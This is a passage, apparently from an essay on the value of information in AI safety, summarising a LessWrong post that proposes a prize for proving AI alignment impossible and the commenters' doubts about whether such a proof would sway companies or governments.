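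A proof that alignment is impossible would be another way of finding out. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for one. Its title refers to the calculation physicists made before the first nuclear test, which showed that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In the post's hypothetical, the calculation shows that it would. Governments could then have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. Without the calculation, the first test in July 1945 would have killed everybody. The post raises the question of whether people are now neglecting the equivalent calculation for AI, and notes that the prize money will never be spent if nobody can prove impossibility.

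Commenters objected that alignment might have no equivalent to the physicists' calculation. The physicists had a definite question about a known process, whereas researchers have not agreed on a definition of "alignment" or of a general system. One commenter expected any proof to look more like a climate model, which sceptics could dismiss. Another suspected that a proof would cover only one type of AI, just as a proof that atomic bombs ignite the atmosphere might not apply to hydrogen bombs.

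The proposer also narrowed the goal during the discussion. When a commenter suggested that a fast simulation of very moral people would be an aligned superintelligence, the proposer replied that the goal was to prove that nobody can guarantee alignment at ever higher levels of intelligence. This is weaker than proving alignment impossible and would change q much less. One commenter thought companies would be unlikely to stop for lack of mathematical certainty if they could still be 99.9% confident.

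Several commenters doubted that even a sound proof would change what companies do. One imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the proof's assumptions did not apply to the company's system, and the proposer agreed that this was a real difficulty. Another thought the obstacle was that so many people don't believe AI could become uncontrollable at all, rather than uncertainty about whether alignment is possible. A third compared the situation to economics, where theorists proved that markets balance perfectly under very demanding conditions. Some people took that proof as support for free markets, and others took it as a reason to distrust them.

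Commenters on an older post, *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, disagreed about governments in the same way. One thought a proof of impossibility would justify spending more on bans, and reported that Yampolskiy had called such a proof highly valuable. Another doubted that governments would cooperate even if godlike aliens forbade them to build a general system. A third expected governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of the 11 September 2001 attacks. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give this last view some support, since they followed security incidents and worries about particular models rather than an impossibility proof.

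In the worked example, these doubts reduce the value of a proof without eliminating it. If there is only an even chance that the government would act on bad news, the value of knowing falls from 13.6 to 6.8. The proposer of the prize also agreed that proving alignment possible should win the money, and hoped that failed attempts would at least rule out some unpromising lines of research. But the proposer recognised that a proof of possibility could make people feel safe before anybody had built a safe system, and might speed up development, much as the American atomic bomb showed the Soviet Union that such a weapon would work.
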